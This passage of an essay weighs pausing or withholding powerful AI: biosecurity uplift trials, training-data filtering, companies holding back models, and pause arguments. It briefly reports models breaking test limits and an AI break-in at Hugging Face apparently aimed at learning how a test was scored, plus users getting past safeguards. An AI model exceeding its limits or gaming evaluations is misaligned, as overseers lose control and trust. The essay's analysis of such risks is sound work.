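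Nobody has measured how fast the followers would progress without the leaders, so people who think stopping is futile and people who think it would gain years can both cite the same lag as evidence. The history of the hydrogen bomb suggests that capable rivals need little help once they know something is possible. But the Soviet Union was determined to match the United States, whereas a company that publishes free models may lose interest if nobody is making money from better ones.

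A company that withholds its model alone also achieves less than the lag suggests. Its closest rivals are other closed developers, who may be only weeks behind, and if they don't hold back too, the open developers can follow them instead.

If a company keeps training models but releases none, its rivals can't learn from the models' answers, so they may fall further behind, and outsiders can't tell how far behind they are. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public test scores, so it leaves out the unreleased models that worry employees at OpenAI and Anthropic.

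### Does access make people more dangerous?

Delaying a model protects people only if the model would have helped someone do harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether AI models help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

Researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Participants in both groups worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus, and the participants got no instructions beyond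 the goal of each task.

On the trial's main measure, completing the three central tasks, there was no sign that AI helped: four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). But Hong and colleagues had expected about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the other group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

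Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached that step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

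The participants' experience partly explains why the models didn't help more. People in both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA to use, which a beginner can't easily spot. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

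In the earlier example based on Bostrom's reasoning, the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization was equally likely to fall anywhere from 1 to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale. On that assumption, multiplying the number of capable attackers by 1.4 adds about five percentage points to the risk, and multiplying it by 2.6 adds about fourteen. Either increase would be serious, but both are far smaller than the fiftyfold increase that made powerful AI look alarming in that example.

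The results are different for work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models often did better alone than with a beginner's help. Nearly 90% of the participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

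Together, the studies suggest that in 2025 an attacker's main obstacle was a lack of practical skill, which also seems to have been part of Aum Shinrikyo's problem. This obstacle may not last. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, cites evidence that current models can accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. It also describes a system that joins AI models to a two-armed robot and grows cells about as well as a person does. All the models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, so someone who wants to release a powerful model today can't rely on that result.

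### Removing dangerous text from training

A developer could also release the model but withhold dangerous knowledge from it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text about dangerous biology before training. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones, which came to about 8% of the main training data. In one version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents. In another, a second program checked some of them and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

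The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in their other abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material. Earlier safeguards, which train a finished model to refuse or forget, usually fail after a few hundred steps of further training because the model still has the knowledge. The filtered models resisted learning the material for up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million words and word fragments of relevant text.

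Filtering dangerous information out of the training data is the most promising idea for open-weight models, since it doesn't require the developer to keep control over them. It resembles the fine-grained relinquishment that Kurzweil favored. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a question or let the model search for it. None of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested could withstand an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

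Their models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters compared with about 500 billion for Beam. A much more capable model might work out some of what it hadn't read. Filtering seems unlikely to work for cyberattacks, because the dangerous knowledge is largely the same as the knowledge a good programmer needs.

### What companies have held back

Companies have begun to withhold abilities they consider dangerous. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It released the model that month but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. If open models remain six to seven months behind, anyone will be able to download one with similar abilities by about April 2027.

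Later in September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI held it back because of how the model itself might behave, whereas it had restricted GPT-6 Astra mainly because people might misuse it.

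In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, with no human attacker behind the break-in. METR, an independent group that investigated, concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

Keeping a model from the public doesn't prevent this kind of harm, so the company would have to contain the model better or stop using it.

OpenAI also gave up fairly little with these decisions, because it could still sell Astra for everything else. Holding back is easier when the sacrifice is small, as it was with the biologists' pauses. Anthropic's safety policy once went further, committing the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this pledge, and it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The news site Transformer covered the change in *The end of voluntary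 pauses*.

Anthropic thus wrote the replaceability argument into its policy. The new rule makes some sense, since a company that is far ahead can pause without anyone overtaking it, while a company in a close race would probably just lose the lead by pausing. But if every company has the same rule and the race stays close, none of them will ever pause, however dangerous the models become. A promise to pause if the others do would avoid this.

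The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models for cyber risk covers certain closed models but apparently not open ones so far, according to The Next Web. A company that submits its model for review could therefore face more scrutiny than one that publishes its model's weights.

### How Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026, Amodei described the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Despite his doubts about humanity's maturity, he wanted governments to start with limited rules, partly because heavy ones often backfire and may coerce people who turn out to be right about the risks. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, once there was better evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

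Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement, pointing to his description of the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap". His company, Anthropic, is competing for that money, so he was in the trap he described. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

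In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title recalls *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter from employees. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them as a first step toward the coordination he called for. Anthropic committed to doing so regardless of what other companies did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

This is more consistent with his January essay than it looks, because the replaceability argument he made there doesn't rule out everyone slowing down together. The attack on Hugging Face also happened between the two essays, and it is the kind of concrete evidence he had said would justify stronger action.

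He was right to start with the evaluators. A company can let them in without losing much ground to its rivals, and the rest of the plan depends on something like them, because no company will slow down under an agreement if it can't tell whether its competitors are secretly training a better model. But the evaluators work only at companies that invite them, and they can't make anyone slow down.

### Should anyone build it at all?

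The physicist Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that people should not build AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Humans are so effective because they combine these three properties, and he thinks that a system with more of all three than humans have would be beyond anyone's control. He argues that it would take power from the companies and governments that expect to gain power from it.

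He also expects AI to spread the ability to make new weapons, but most of his case doesn't depend on human violence. He would still allow "Tool AI", which could be extremely capable as long as it lacked at least one of the three properties. He thinks such tools could provide most of the benefits people hope for, including new medicines.

Tool AI addresses the fear of losing control better than it addresses the self-destruction argument. A narrow system that designs proteins and acts only on instructions would be a tool in Aguirre's sense, but a person could still use it to design a weapon. He accepts that tools carry risks and thinks we can govern them as we govern other powerful technologies. This is not very reassuring to anyone who doubts that people can be trusted with those technologies.

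His answer to the replaceability argument is more original. He denies that such AI is inevitable, because training it takes enormous computing power and only a handful of companies make the specialized chips. Governments could require developers to report how much computing they use, set hard limits on it, and have chipmakers build those limits into the hardware. Controlling chips would then slow the spread of such AI, much as controlling uranium and plutonium has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Reflection's 10,500 chips suggest that a serious training project would be hard to hide from inspectors. He would also impose strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems.

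But methods improve, so a computing limit that is safe today may not stay safe. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If governments set the limit at a tenth of the dangerous amount, it would be too loose after about two years. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer match the performance of the best models within a year. Governments would have to keep tightening the limits, and eventually they might have to control ordinary computers. Uranium controls don't have this problem, because the amount needed for a bomb doesn't shrink every year.

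Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, set out much of the case against slowing down in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued that a pause would hold back safety research too, because people learn to make AI safe by studying capable models. A pause would probably not cover every country, so the work would move to places where developers take less care. If chips kept improving during the pause, developers could also make a sudden leap when it ended, which would be more dangerous than steady progress.

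Her point about other countries is the hardest for Aguirre to answer, because every government that can make or buy enough chips would have to agree to his limits. The sudden leap is less of a problem for him, since he would limit total computing and not just the length of a pause. Developers could still learn a lot about safety without training stronger models, because they already have models they can't reliably control.

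Delaying powerful AI could also mean that people die whom it would have saved. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would result in 30 million deaths that could have been prevented. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.37 percentage points (30 million divided by 8.2 billion). Counting future generations would make this threshold much lower, and a smaller estimate of AI's benefits would also lower it.

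Even if the risk is around 10%, the delay has to reduce it by at least 0.37 percentage points to meet the threshold. The reduction could easily be that large if companies spent the year fixing the faults that made OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But if they just waited for the limits to expire, the 30 million people would die without any reduction in the risk, however large it was.
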